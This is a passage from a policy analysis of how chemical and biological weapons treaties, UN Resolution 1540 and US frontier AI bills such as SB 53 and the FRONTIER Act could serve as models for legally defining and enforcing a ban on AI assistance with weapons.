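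Syria officially had a National Authority but no implementing legislation. The OPCW's annex for 2025 still listed Syria as having "No legislation", with a draft in preparation and the last update dating from 2020. The OPCW ran a workshop to help Syria draft its law in the 12 months to July 2020, the same period as the Al-Lataminah finding. Better legislation would probably not have stopped the attacks, because Syrian prosecutors worked for the government whose air force carried them out.

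The routine inspections did not expose the breach either, since they covered what Syria had declared. The evidence came from the attacks, and the Executive Council reasoned that if Syria was still using sarin, its declaration had to be incomplete. The rest of the evidence came out after Assad fell in December 2024 and the new authorities opened sites and records. In June 2026 they added facilities, munitions and storage sites to the declaration. OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

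The convention's members restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026, although 19 of the 26 issues the OPCW had raised were still open. Abdulghany explains that they had created a special route for Syria to reward cooperation before the work was finished.

### Russia

Russia is a stronger test of national law because the OPCW's 2025 annex lists its legislation as covering all initial measures. Its entry is also marked as updated in 2025, with a submission received, and is identical to Switzerland's. Russia's criminal code also punishes the use of weapons of mass destruction that its treaties forbid.

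The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. The following March, somebody poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Britain blames Russian operatives. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, which Britain delivered in November 2026, also accuses Russia of poisoning the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2020, and says Russia very probably killed him with another toxin in 2024. It also accuses Russian troops of using riot control agents as a method of warfare against Ukrainian forces, which the convention forbids.

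Russia denies these accusations, and the OPCW's findings are narrower than Britain's. In 2018 the OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the Salisbury poison without saying who had used it. Tests it arranged in 2020 found a Novichok-type nerve agent in Navalny's samples. In November 2024 it reported finding CS, a tear gas, in samples from a Ukrainian trench, again without saying who was responsible. In November 2026 Ukraine published its own investigation, in which it blames Russia. Britain says OPCW staff have confirmed that the investigation's methods meet their standards, and wants the OPCW to identify those responsible next.

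In 2018 British prosecutors used the Chemical Weapons Act to charge two Russian suspects with using Novichok, among other offences. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and no court has tried the suspects. If Britain's account is right, Russia's own statute did not prevent the crime.

Sudan is a similar but less certain case. Its laws also cover every initial measure, and in its statement Britain raises concern about reports of systematic chemical weapons use there. Britain treats the reports as unproven and has asked Sudan to complete a national investigation and share the findings, which for now leaves the inquiry to the government under suspicion.

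### How much of the assurance comes from law

The convention relies mostly on national criminal law, licensing and police to stop terrorist groups and rogue chemists, because the OPCW does not patrol laboratories. It relies on both national law and inspectors to stop chemical companies from diverting their products. The law requires companies to make declarations, which the inspectors check.

National laws are almost no use against a government that breaks the ban itself. Russia and Syria are at opposite ends of the OPCW's table of national laws, and no other member could have predicted from this what investigators would find or allege. Declarations and routine inspections are more useful, because they verified the destruction of large stockpiles in both countries, but they work best at sites a government has declared. Members can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in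 another member's territory, but nobody did so in the convention's first 25 years.

A weapons-assistance ban could imitate the legal part fairly quickly. A treaty could oblige states to criminalise the help, name an office and report their laws, and a small secretariat could grade the texts. The rest of the convention's machinery has no international counterpart for AI yet:

- **Agreed lists.** The schedules tell every government which chemicals to control. No treaty says which AI abilities or which kinds of answer count as weapons help.
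- **Declarations.** No treaty obliges states to tell an international body which models their companies have trained or how those models performed in tests.
- **Inspection.** No foreign or international inspector has a treaty right to enter an AI laboratory and test a model there.
- **Investigation.** No international team has the job of establishing, after an attack, whether an AI system helped and whose system it was.
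- **Penalties.** No organisation can suspend a state's rights because it tolerated such help.

Investigation may be the hardest part to build in a ban on AI help with weapons. Sarin leaves traces that a laboratory can identify, which is how the world learned that Syria's declaration was false. A poisoner who used a chatbot would leave traces in the company's logs and on his computer, but there might be no company logs if he ran a downloaded model.

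AI could be easier to inspect than chemicals in one respect, because very few companies train frontier models. In Britain alone, 66 organisations declare organic chemical production, and the OPCW's revised budget for 2027 provides for 241 industrial inspections worldwide. An AI inspectorate could test every frontier model each year with a fraction of those inspections, although it would still miss small and downloaded models, much as the OPCW missed Syria's undeclared sites.

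It would also need reliable funding. In October 2026 the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, warned that the organisation might have to cut core activities because members, particularly the United States, had not paid their dues on time. A national regulator at least avoids that problem, because its own parliament funds it.

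## Resolution 1540: passing and enforcing laws as the duty itself

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 makes national law the main duty, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention national law helps members keep a wider promise about chemical weapons. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. A state can therefore prove part of its compliance by showing its statutes, and many governments would like to be able to do the same under a ban on AI help with weapons.

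### Why the Security Council turned to national law

Before 2004, most weapons treaties dealt with what governments did. Merriam writes in a law journal article that the rules on biological weapons focused on states for decades, while private groups' ability to make such weapons became a newer and perhaps more serious worry. In February 2004 the Pakistani nuclear scientist A. Q. Khan confessed on television to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

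The Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April. The United States and Britain sponsored it, according to the International Peace Institute's *Expert Group of the 1540 Committee* (2012). It began as a broader plan against the spread of weapons, and *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how it narrowed into a code of conduct that all five permanent members could accept.

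Treaties bind only the states that join them, but Resolution 1540 binds every UN member because the Security Council adopted it under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chapter VII lets the Council give binding orders when it finds a threat to international peace, and Chatham House explains that the Council had declared the spread of these weapons to be such a threat. Syria, for example, signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but did not ratify it, yet Resolution 1540 still obliged it to outlaw biological weapons for private people.

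### What the resolution requires

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* contains three binding duties, each in its own numbered paragraph:

1. States must not give any form of support to non-state actors who try to obtain or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.
2. States must "adopt and enforce appropriate effective laws" that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, develop, transport, transfer or use the weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices, assistance and finance.
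3. States must control the materials. They have to account for them, guard them, police their borders against trafficking, and run export controls that include checks on the final user and penalties for breaches.

A non-state actor is a person or organisation not acting under the lawful authority of any state. The definition covers an official who sells secrets on his own account, but not a soldier carrying out lawful orders.

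A state can prove that it has adopted a law by producing the statute, but it can prove enforcement only with evidence from its police, customs officers and courts. The resolution does not define "appropriate" or "effective".

The second duty covers assistance, so every country should have an offence of helping a private weapons project. Each country's wording determines whether the offence applies to a company whose AI model provided the help. The resolution is narrower than the proposed AI ban because it does not cover radiological weapons or cyberattacks.

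### Syria's matrix

The Council created a committee of all its members to monitor how states carry out the resolution, and a small Group of Experts has assisted the committee since 2005. The experts prepare a table for each country, called the 1540 matrix, that records its weapons-related laws and enforcement measures. They work mainly from governments' reports and add other official information, including what governments have told international organisations. Each country can comment on its draft. According to the 1540 Committee's *1540 Matrices*, the committee publishes a matrix only with that country's consent.

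Syria's matrix is useful to read because it is short and its marks vary. The 1540 Committee (2020) approved it on 9 December 2020. Syria sent its first report in October 2004, three more in 2005 and the last in May 2013, before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The matrix also lists nuclear safety agreements that Syria ratified in 2017 and 2018, so the experts evidently looked beyond Syria's reports.

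The central part has 12 rows, most of them for acts that a state must outlaw, such as manufacturing a weapon or financing one. Each row has six cells to mark, three for the law (nuclear, chemical and biological) and three for enforcement and penalties. An "X" means the committee considers that the state has taken the required steps or has cited a specific legal basis. A question mark means the laws the state cited may be incomplete or irrelevant. A blank means the committee has too little information, and "NA" means the row does not apply.

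In the row for manufacture, Syria has an X for nuclear weapons, where the experts cite a 2005 decree on radiation sources among other laws. It has a question mark for chemical weapons, where they cite only a general Arms Act, the constitution and Syria's ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. None of these obviously makes it a crime for a chemist to produce sarin. Of the 12 cells on chemical weapons law, five have an X and seven a question mark.

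Some of the Xs are generous. Syria gets one for outlawing assistance with chemical weapons because of a Penal Code article that punishes conspiracy to commit terrorism with 10 to 20 years of hard labour. That article might not cover someone who sold technical advice without joining the plot, and under an AI ban the seller of advice matters most.

The rest of the matrix is mostly blank for chemical and biological weapons. Syria has no entry for securing dangerous chemicals or germs, listing controlled goods, or checking foreign buyers. It has none for "intangible technology transfers", which means sending know-how abroad by email, download or conversation. It also has none for catch-all controls, which cover any export, listed or not, that the exporter knows is meant for a weapons programme.

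The committee approved the American matrix on the same day. The 1540 Committee (2020) gave the United States an X in every cell that takes a mark, and the matrix is 41 pages long, compared with 15 for Syria's. But even this matrix contains little about enforcement in practice. In the row for assistance, the enforcement column cites the sections of the criminal code that set the penalties but doesn't mention whether prosecutors have used them. A few cells are more informative. For example, one records that US customs deploys more than 2,360 agriculture specialists at 167 ports of entry.

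The committee states on every matrix that it is not a tool for measuring compliance, and that an X does not necessarily mean that a state has fully met its obligations. A government therefore cannot present these marks as a finding that it has complied. The committee says the matrices are meant to help it arrange technical assistance and talk to governments about their laws. A foreign ministry that doubts another state's compliance can still read the citations in that state's matrix and judge for itself.

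### Two decades of reports

The resolution asked states for first reports within six months, by October 2004. By October 2025, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to a statement by the committee's chair (1540 Committee, 2025). Thirty-nine states had also submitted voluntary action plans. The duty seems to have led states to pass laws. The 1540 Committee (2011) found that the number of countries with laws against biological weapons had risen significantly since 2008, though other pressures, such as the fear of terrorism, also encouraged such laws.

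According to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), only six of the nine posts for experts who check these laws were filled in March 2026. That left each expert about 32 of the 193 UN members to cover, and the American matrix alone cites hundreds of provisions.

The template dates from 2017. At a Council debate in August 2025, South Korea's delegate asked the committee to consider whether the template still suited new technology, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*. The Council has ordered a full review of how states are carrying out the resolution, to be held before December 2027 (United Nations, 2022). The committee has started updating the matrices for the review and asked governments for new information by the end of May 2026. Britain plans to redo its matrix from scratch, its expert told UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026),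 the newsletter of the UN disarmament office's 1540 unit.

Individual entries in a matrix can go out of date quickly. The American matrix, approved in 2020, repeatedly cites the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards as evidence that the United States secures its chemical plants, but Congress let the programme's legal authority expire in July 2023.

### Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention

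Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, contains an older, less detailed version of the same duty. Each member must take "any necessary measures" to prohibit and prevent the development, production, stockpiling, acquisition or retention of biological weapons on its territory and anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. Each member decides which measures are necessary. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty does not require members to enact criminal penalties, name a national office or report their laws.

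The convention also has no inspectorate. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) counted 189 members in August 2025, when they were still negotiating over verification and national implementation. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, told the meeting that the convention lacked independent verification, reliable funding and dedicated technical staff. Under a political agreement outside the treaty, members are supposed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and laws, but many do not take part.

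The American record shows that Article IV binds even a willing government only loosely. The United States ratified the convention in March 1975 but didn't make the prohibition a federal crime until May 1990, when the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act became law. Britain had passed its own statute in 1974, before it ratified. Nobody had the job of pointing out the 15-year American gap, and it wasn't a clear breach, since the government could argue that its existing controls were all that was necessary.

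An AI treaty that borrowed the wording of Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention would be easy to sign but would produce almost no evidence of compliance. The Soviet Union belonged to that convention while running a secret biological weapons programme. Resolution 1540 improves on Article IV because it specifies which acts national laws must cover, asks states for a report and has a committee read it.

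### Draft rows for an AI matrix

The 1540 template could supply most of the rows for a ban on AI help with weapons. Its row on assistance would become the central offence, and its rows on guarding dangerous materials would become a rule on guarding model weights, the files that contain a trained model and let anyone who has them run it. The rows on testing, incident reports, whistleblowers and the state's own systems are new. The draft below separates the legal text a state would cite from the record it would have to show.

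| Row | Legal provision to cite | Record to cite |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | Offence of supplying an AI system that gives material help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon | Investigations, charges and verdicts |
| Help with cyberattacks | Same offence for serious cyberattacks | Investigations, charges and verdicts |
| Attempts, accomplices and finance | Penalties for people who try to get or give such help, pay for it, or strip out a model's safeguards for that purpose | Cases, including failed ones |
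| Testing before release | Duty to measure uplift and to withhold a model that gives too much | Models tested; releases that the results delayed or changed |
| Incident reports | Duty to report critical safety incidents by a deadline | Reports received and the regulator's response |
| Security of model weights | Required protection against theft by outsiders and staff | Audits and the faults they found |
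| Checks on users | Identity and purpose checks before a user gets advanced biology or hacking functions | Applications refused and accounts closed |
| Transfers abroad | Controls on sending weights overseas and on remote use by foreign customers | Licences granted and refused |
| Catch-all | Duty that applies to a model of any size when the supplier knows of a weapons purpose | Cases involving small or downloadable models |
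| Regulator | Named office with power to demand documents and test models | Staff, budget and inspections |
| Whistleblowers | Right to report to the regulator and to an international body | Reports received and complaints of retaliation |
| State systems | Law or published order that applies the ban to the armed forces, intelligence agencies and their contractors | Name of the official who checks, and date of the last check |

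Each row would need separate marks for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons and for cyberattacks, wherever the distinction makes sense. Syria got Xs for its nuclear laws in rows where it got question marks for its chemical laws, and a single mark would have hidden the difference. A country might similarly have strict rules on AI and biology but none on hacking.

The marking rules should also be stricter than the committee's. A penalty clause would earn an X for the law, but an X for the enforcement record would require evidence of enforcement from, say, the previous two years. Each mark would carry a date, and a state would have to report any repeal. A country without AI developers should be able to enter "NA" in the row on testing, but not in the rows on criminal offences, because anyone with a suitable computer can run a downloaded model.

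A matrix like this would take little work to build. The text column could be filled in now for the countries that have frontier AI laws, but most of those laws are so recent that the record column would be nearly empty.

### How much to trust the answers

Governments supply most of the information that the 1540 experts assess, and they may overstate their own compliance. The risk is small for legal texts. When Syria cited its constitution and a treaty ratification as a ban on making chemical weapons, the experts gave the claim a question mark. Six people working from New York can check legal texts this way, as can any university law faculty, but they can't tell whether a prosecutor has dropped a case under pressure. The 1540 experts cannot investigate, and they visit a country only when it invites them. An AI matrix should therefore let experts use court records, press reports and evidence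 from whistleblowers, and should publish a government's objections next to the marks without letting it block publication.

The governments that need checking might not allow this. The 1540 Committee approves its experts' proposals only if no member objects. Russia told the Council in August 2025 that giving the committee control and oversight functions was unacceptable, and the United States accused Russia of keeping the experts away from training events and conferences, including some on synthetic pathogens. The committee failed to agree on a programme of work for 2025 after six drafts, though it approved the 2026 programme after minor changes to a single draft. If the Council ran an AI matrix in the same way, the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers, could each block the experts grading them.

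Countries vary greatly in their capacity to pass and enforce laws. Six of the 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have passed export control laws, according to the 1540 unit's newsletter, and Liberia last sent a national report in 2013. As with the OPCW's figures, a blank in a poor country's matrix usually means that officials lacked the time to fill it in. This matters less for an AI ban, since few countries have frontier developers and most of those have enough lawyers. If a country with a leading AI laboratory left the testing row blank, its partners would be right to treat that as a choice. Capacity would still be a problem where a poorer country hosts large data centres, or where its police have to trace somebody using a downloaded model.

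The most serious weakness is that other governments can learn almost nothing from the matrix about a state's own weapons work. In December 2020 the committee gave Syria an X for having a law against the use of chemical weapons. Eight months earlier, OPCW investigators had found reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin. The X was not a mistake, because the Penal Code article it cites concerns terrorism and the resolution's second duty concerns non-state actors. The committee also says that its matrices do not prejudge any discussion of compliance elsewhere in the Council. By March 2026, after Assad's fall, OPCW staff had visited more than 20 sites in a year and collected over 6,000 documents, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). They were still trying to establish how large the programme had been.

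Only one of the resolution's three duties, the ban on supporting non-state actors, directly limits what a government itself may do. For that duty, the matrix has a single row, which contains no marks and records what the government has declared. In its entry, Syria reports that it gives no assistance "to any party whatsoever" for activities related to weapons of mass destruction.

The row on state systems in the draft matrix is meant to narrow this gap, and governments will probably resist it more than any other row. Many would leave it blank or cite a secret order. Treaty partners would still learn from a blank row that the rest of the matrix covered only the country's companies and citizens, and that they needed inspectors, intelligence or whistleblowers to learn about its army.

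## Defining prohibited AI assistance in criminal and regulatory law

The central offence in the draft AI matrix is supplying an AI system that gives material help with a weapon. The matrix does not define material help, and American legislators who have tried to define it have used different wording. A treaty partner reading one of their texts must first work out what kind of thing it forbids.

### Four things a law could forbid

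The simplest rule would forbid outputs, meaning a model's answers to users, that help with weapons. A court could read the conversation and decide whether an answer helped. But the authorities would seldom see the conversation unless the company reported it. A model's answers to the same question also vary, so a company that had tested one a thousand times could still break the law the next time someone asked it.

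A legislature could instead forbid companies to offer a model with a dangerous capability, as the weapons example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* would. A regulator could test for the capability before release. But the same knowledge makes a model useful to both poisoners and hospitals, and testers may miss a capability because they asked the wrong questions. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a think-tank commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring what a model can do with weapons or hacking.

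A rule about release would let a company sell a capable model if it added adequate safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and checks on who is asking. A regulator can test these safeguards, but lawyers would argue over what is adequate, and anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. The drafter also has to define release carefully. In December 2024 a group led by U.S. Senator Mitt Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an office to review models before deployment and counted open-source publication as deployment. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

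The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill still before Congress, does not count sharing a model as deployment when a company does so mainly to let someone else develop or evaluate it. Without such an exception, a company would break the ban by sending a dangerous model to the people best able to assess its dangers.

Finally, a law could forbid only intentional or knowing help with a weapon. This would leave vaccine laboratories alone, but it would do little about a company that carelessly released a dangerous model. A sensible state would probably regulate the release of models and make intentional help a crime.

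### Proof of guilt and proof of risk

In a criminal trial, prosecutors usually have to prove what the accused knew or intended. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, ranks four degrees of fault. A person can act purposely, knowingly, recklessly (by ignoring a risk he is aware of) or negligently (by missing a risk he should have noticed).

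An engineer who removes a model's safeguards for a client he knows to be planning an attack acts knowingly. Executives who read that their model can coach a beginner in making a weapon, and release it anyway in the hope that no one will misuse it, are probably only reckless. If one country's offence covers recklessness and another's requires knowledge, both have made it a crime to help with a weapon, but only the first can convict the executives.

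Knowledge is harder to establish for a company, because courts must decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. American federal courts generally hold a company responsible for what its employees knew while doing their jobs, whereas English courts traditionally looked to its most senior people. If a safety tester knew about the danger and the directors did not, the same company could be guilty in the United States but not in England.

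California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the FRONTIER Act both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very serious incident. A regulator therefore has to show what a competent developer would have foreseen, but does not have to prove that anyone was hurt or that anyone at the company intended harm.

The FRONTIER Act goes further and lets benefits offset the risk. Independent assessors would check whether the largest developers had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines risk as acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the probability and size of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 20,000 people. The expected toll is two deaths a year. If the model is also expected to save 100 lives a year through better medicine, its developer would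 pass the test under the simplest reading.

A ban does not normally work like this, since no amount of medical benefit entitles a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention to make sarin for a terrorist group. The bill's defenders could reply that any useful technology could be misused, and that a rule that allowed no risk would forbid all capable models. This is a good argument for the test as regulation, but it also means that a state that passed the bill could not claim to have banned AI help with weapons outright.

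The bill's penalties follow the same division between risk and guilt. Under the July version, the government could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) lists a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying the order. Only wilful violations are crimes, and the crime is defying the order, not helping with a weapon. A treaty modelled on Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention would require states to criminalise the help itself, so the United States would need a separate offence, although older weapons laws might cover part of it.

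### Three American wordings

SB 53 is in force, but the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July 2026, is not. Its definitions may still change, because Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November without the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The third text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Latta of Ohio proposed in June. It would let companies share information about dangerous AI, or agree to delay a release, without breaking antitrust law, but it is not a ban.

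| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, July text | House amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of help | "expert-level assistance" | "assistance that is not publicly available" | "substantially facilitate" |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | The same, plus cyber | The same, plus "offensive cyber" |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same as SB 53 | None |
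| Publicly accessible information | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Lawful federal activity | Excluded | Excluded | Included |
| Models | General-purpose, above 10^26 operations | General-purpose, above 10^26 operations | Any AI |

"Expert-level" describes the quality of the help. The term fits the main worry, that a beginner could get the advice a specialist would give, but SB 53 does not define it. A model might give an expert-level explanation of something in every textbook, so SB 53 relies heavily on its separate exclusion for public information.

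The federal phrase "not publicly available" describes how rare the help is, so even a small unpublished tip could qualify if it led to a large enough risk. Read literally, the phrase would exclude any help from a free chatbot, because that help is itself available to the public. A court would presumably reject this reading because it would make the clause meaningless, but a careful drafter would rule it out in the text.

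"Substantially facilitate" describes the effect on the weapons project and comes closest to uplift. The amendment is very broad because it requires only that an AI system have the potential for that effect. This breadth does little harm in a rule that lets companies cooperate, because a company loses nothing when the rule covers its model. But in a criminal ban, the same words could expose anyone who sells a good AI chemistry tutor to prosecution.

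The wordings also cover different kinds of hacking. California's SB 53 covers a cyberattack only when the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal asks a model to write malware and launches it himself, SB 53's definition excludes the incident, but the FRONTIER Act could cover it as help with a cyber weapon. However, the FRONTIER Act's list of definitions does not include "cyber weapon", and the House amendment does not explain what makes one "offensive".

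SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, so they would not apply to a model built only for biology, however large. The 2024 Senate bill would have covered models designed for biology, chemistry, nuclear work or hacking if they passed the same computing threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let the government raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it, even though better algorithms keep making smaller models more capable.

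Other states' laws probably add little variety. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the federal draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act largely followed the recent state laws in defining catastrophic risk.

### The casualty threshold and the exclusions

The threshold of harm to 50 people or $1 billion in damage keeps regulators and companies focused on disasters. It covers harm a developer should foresee, so it can be met before an incident happens. Property includes intangible things such as data. The FRONTIER Act excludes falls in share value, but SB 53 does not.

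A threshold of 50 victims would also exclude most of the chemical attacks that have caused international concern in recent years. An assassination attempt like the one on Sergei Skripal would normally fall far below it. By common counts, the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and severely injured about 50, so by its results it would meet the threshold only if deaths and serious injuries were added together. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets no minimum number of victims, so a state that put this threshold in its criminal law would ban much less than the convention does.

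SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act both exclude information that people can find in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". This addresses developers' fair objection to being liable for repeating information from a library book. A company still cannot defend itself by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same information.

Finding public information takes skill. If the missing step appears in an obscure article in a language the user cannot read, the step is publicly accessible, and the model's translation of it arguably falls within the exclusion for public information. An uplift test would show a large effect, because people without the model would never have found the article, but the exclusion depends only on whether a source exists. The exclusion also covers more over time, because once somebody posts a dangerous recipe online, companies could argue that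 their models may repeat it.

Under the exclusion for lawful activity of the federal government, a developer does not have to count risks from uses such as a defence laboratory's legal use of its model. That may be reasonable in a law that regulates companies, but it would be a serious gap in a treaty, because each government would be excusing whatever its own law allows. If Assad's Syria had passed the same exclusion, its air force could have claimed to be acting lawfully. The Convention avoids this problem by binding states directly, with no exception for conduct that is legal at home.

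### The general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, an approach lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under Article II, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". This exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and domestic law enforcement.

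The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by purpose, so chlorine is legal at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The definition also covers chemicals that are not on the convention's lists. The Novichok that poisoned the Skripals in 2018 was a chemical weapon, although members did not add Novichoks to Schedule 1 until 2020. The types and quantities of a chemical must also fit a permitted purpose, which gives inspectors something to examine besides stated intentions. A small cosmetics firm that stores tonnes of a nerve agent ingredient will struggle to justify it.

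An AI treaty could copy this by forbidding help with toxic chemicals, germs, nuclear material or hacking tools unless the help served a permitted purpose and its type and level of detail fit that purpose. The rule would cover small models and attacks on a single person, because whether a purpose was permitted would not depend on how powerful the model was or how many people an attack might kill.

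A law that bans AI assistance based on purpose must specify whose purpose matters. Inspectors can compare a chemical plant owner's stated aims with his stocks, but an AI developer wants to sell subscriptions and cannot see its users' aims. Judging by the developer's purpose would make almost every release legal, while judging by the user's would put a company in breach whenever a user deceived it. Drafters could avoid both problems by applying the purpose test to users and knowing accomplices, and a risk test to companies. They would also need a substitute for limits on quantity, since one copy of a file is as useful as a thousand, and the closest is the amount of practical detail in the assistance.

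### Four hard cases

A vaccine researcher might ask a model how a virus evades the immune system. The answer is expert-level and may not be in print, but the researcher is not building a weapon. Under SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, the developer's risk therefore comes from giving the same answer to anyone who claims to be a researcher, not from this conversation. A regulator would look at how the company checks its users, and under the FRONTIER Act the vaccine would also count as a benefit. A ban that used the House amendment's wording could cover the model itself, since a model that can answer such questions may well have the potential to facilitate a weapon. The general purpose criterion gives the clearest answer, since it makes the research legal as long as the help fits the research.

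In another case, a model assembles scattered public facts into a usable plan. A company's lawyer would say that the model only output information that was already accessible, and a regulator would answer that nobody had published the plan in a substantially similar form. The regulator has the better argument, because selecting and ordering the facts is much of what an expert adds, but the text does not settle the dispute. The FRONTIER Act's phrase about help that is not publicly available raises the same problem. Under the House amendment's wording or the general purpose criterion, it wouldn't matter where the facts came from.

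Security testers raise the reverse problem. A bank hires one to break into its systems, and he asks a model to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software. His purpose is defensive, but a thief could use the same program. SB 53's weapons clause does not cover cyber tools. The FRONTIER Act could cover the risk that the model creates if an exploit is a cyber weapon and the foreseeable damage exceeds $1 billion. How the House amendment applies depends on whether "offensive" describes what a program does or what its user wants. A purpose test would suit the tester, who can show the bank's written permission, but it would be harder for the developer, who would have to check that permission for thousands of customers.

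Troubleshooting that is harmless in isolation may be the hardest case to write a rule for. Suppose a user asks over several weeks why a culture keeps dying, why a filter clogs and why a powder clumps. A student might ask any of these questions, and a good laboratory manual answers each one, but together the answers could help a beginner get past failures that would otherwise have stopped him. None of the wordings specifies whether to judge one answer, one conversation or everything a customer has asked. The company's help may be expert-level, unpublished and substantial across the whole account even though no single answer is any of these.

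If a user spreads his questions over three companies, each may give him little help. Prosecutors could still convict him of a crime defined by purpose, because his purpose was criminal from the start, but they would have to catch him first. A regulator could require companies to look for suspicious patterns across an account, though this would somewhat reduce the privacy of ordinary students.

### Two states that ban different things

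Suppose two states join a treaty that copies the Global Call's proposed ban on deploying AI systems that "facilitate" weapons development. State A bans companies from releasing a frontier model that carries a catastrophic risk, as SB 53 defines it. State B makes it a crime for anyone to knowingly use AI to help with a prohibited weapon, and adopts the general purpose criterion.

If a company publishes a large downloadable model even though its own tests show that the model can guide a beginner towards a biological weapon capable of killing thousands, State A can punish the company. State B cannot, because the company does not know of any particular person with a prohibited purpose. If a man uses a small downloaded model to help a friend make a nerve agent and poison one person, State B can prosecute him, but the model is too small and the victims too few for State A's law to apply.

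Each government could truthfully say that it had put the treaty into national law and accuse the other of leaving out the dangerous part. On a matrix like the 1540 Committee's, both would probably get an X in the row for help with weapons, because each has a law on the subject with a penalty, even though their companies and citizens would be free to do different things.

Agreeing on what "facilitate" means would take more work than copying an existing definition. Khan observes that American state laws, the EU's code of practice and companies' voluntary commitments do not share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so combining them even for one federal law would be a substantial drafting project. OpenAI's blueprint ties evaluations, whistleblower protection and liability to "severe risk" without defining the term. Khan also notes that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber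 incidents in 2022 and still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

Negotiators could reduce the problem by putting worked cases in an annex to the treaty. Each state would have to explain how its law treats the vaccine researcher, the assembled plan, the security tester and the patient troubleshooter, and whether that treatment changes when the person works for the government. A ministry's lawyers would need a few days to write the explanations, and other governments could compare them before relying on another state's statute.

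## Whether existing weapons crimes and export controls reach AI outputs

Most countries already make it a crime to build a biological or chemical weapon or to help someone build one, and many restrict the export of dangerous know-how. These laws cover a good deal, but mostly the conduct of users and of people who knowingly help them. If they covered help from an AI model, a government could cite them as its implementing legislation as soon as it joined a ban, and so avoid the problem of drafting a new law.

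### What the American offences forbid

Section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code punishes anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon by up to life in prison. It also punishes anyone who "knowingly assists a foreign state or any organization to do so". Congress wrote the section to implement the Biological Weapons Convention, so it already enforces a treaty ban through domestic criminal law, as a government would want its AI laws to do.

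The assistance clause covers help to states and organisations but does not mention individuals. An engineer who knowingly coached a terrorist group in growing a bacterium would fall under it. If he coached someone working alone, prosecutors would need to use conspiracy or the general federal rule that anyone who aids a crime is guilty of it.

The U.S. law on chemical weapons, Section 229, is broader. It forbids anyone knowingly "to assist or induce, in any way, any person" to make, acquire or use such a weapon, which would easily cover advice. The Attorney General can also sue for a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. In a civil case the government only has to show that a violation is more likely than not, but it must still show that the defendant acted knowingly.

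Section 842(p) of the U.S. Code is the offence closest to what a chatbot does, because it concerns information. It makes it a crime to teach or distribute information on making or using explosives or weapons of mass destruction if the person intends the information to serve a federal crime of violence, or knows that the recipient intends to use it for one. Congress added the section two years after a Department of Justice (1997) report to Congress on bomb-making instructions reviewed existing offences, such as conspiracy and solicitation, and considered the need for additional laws.

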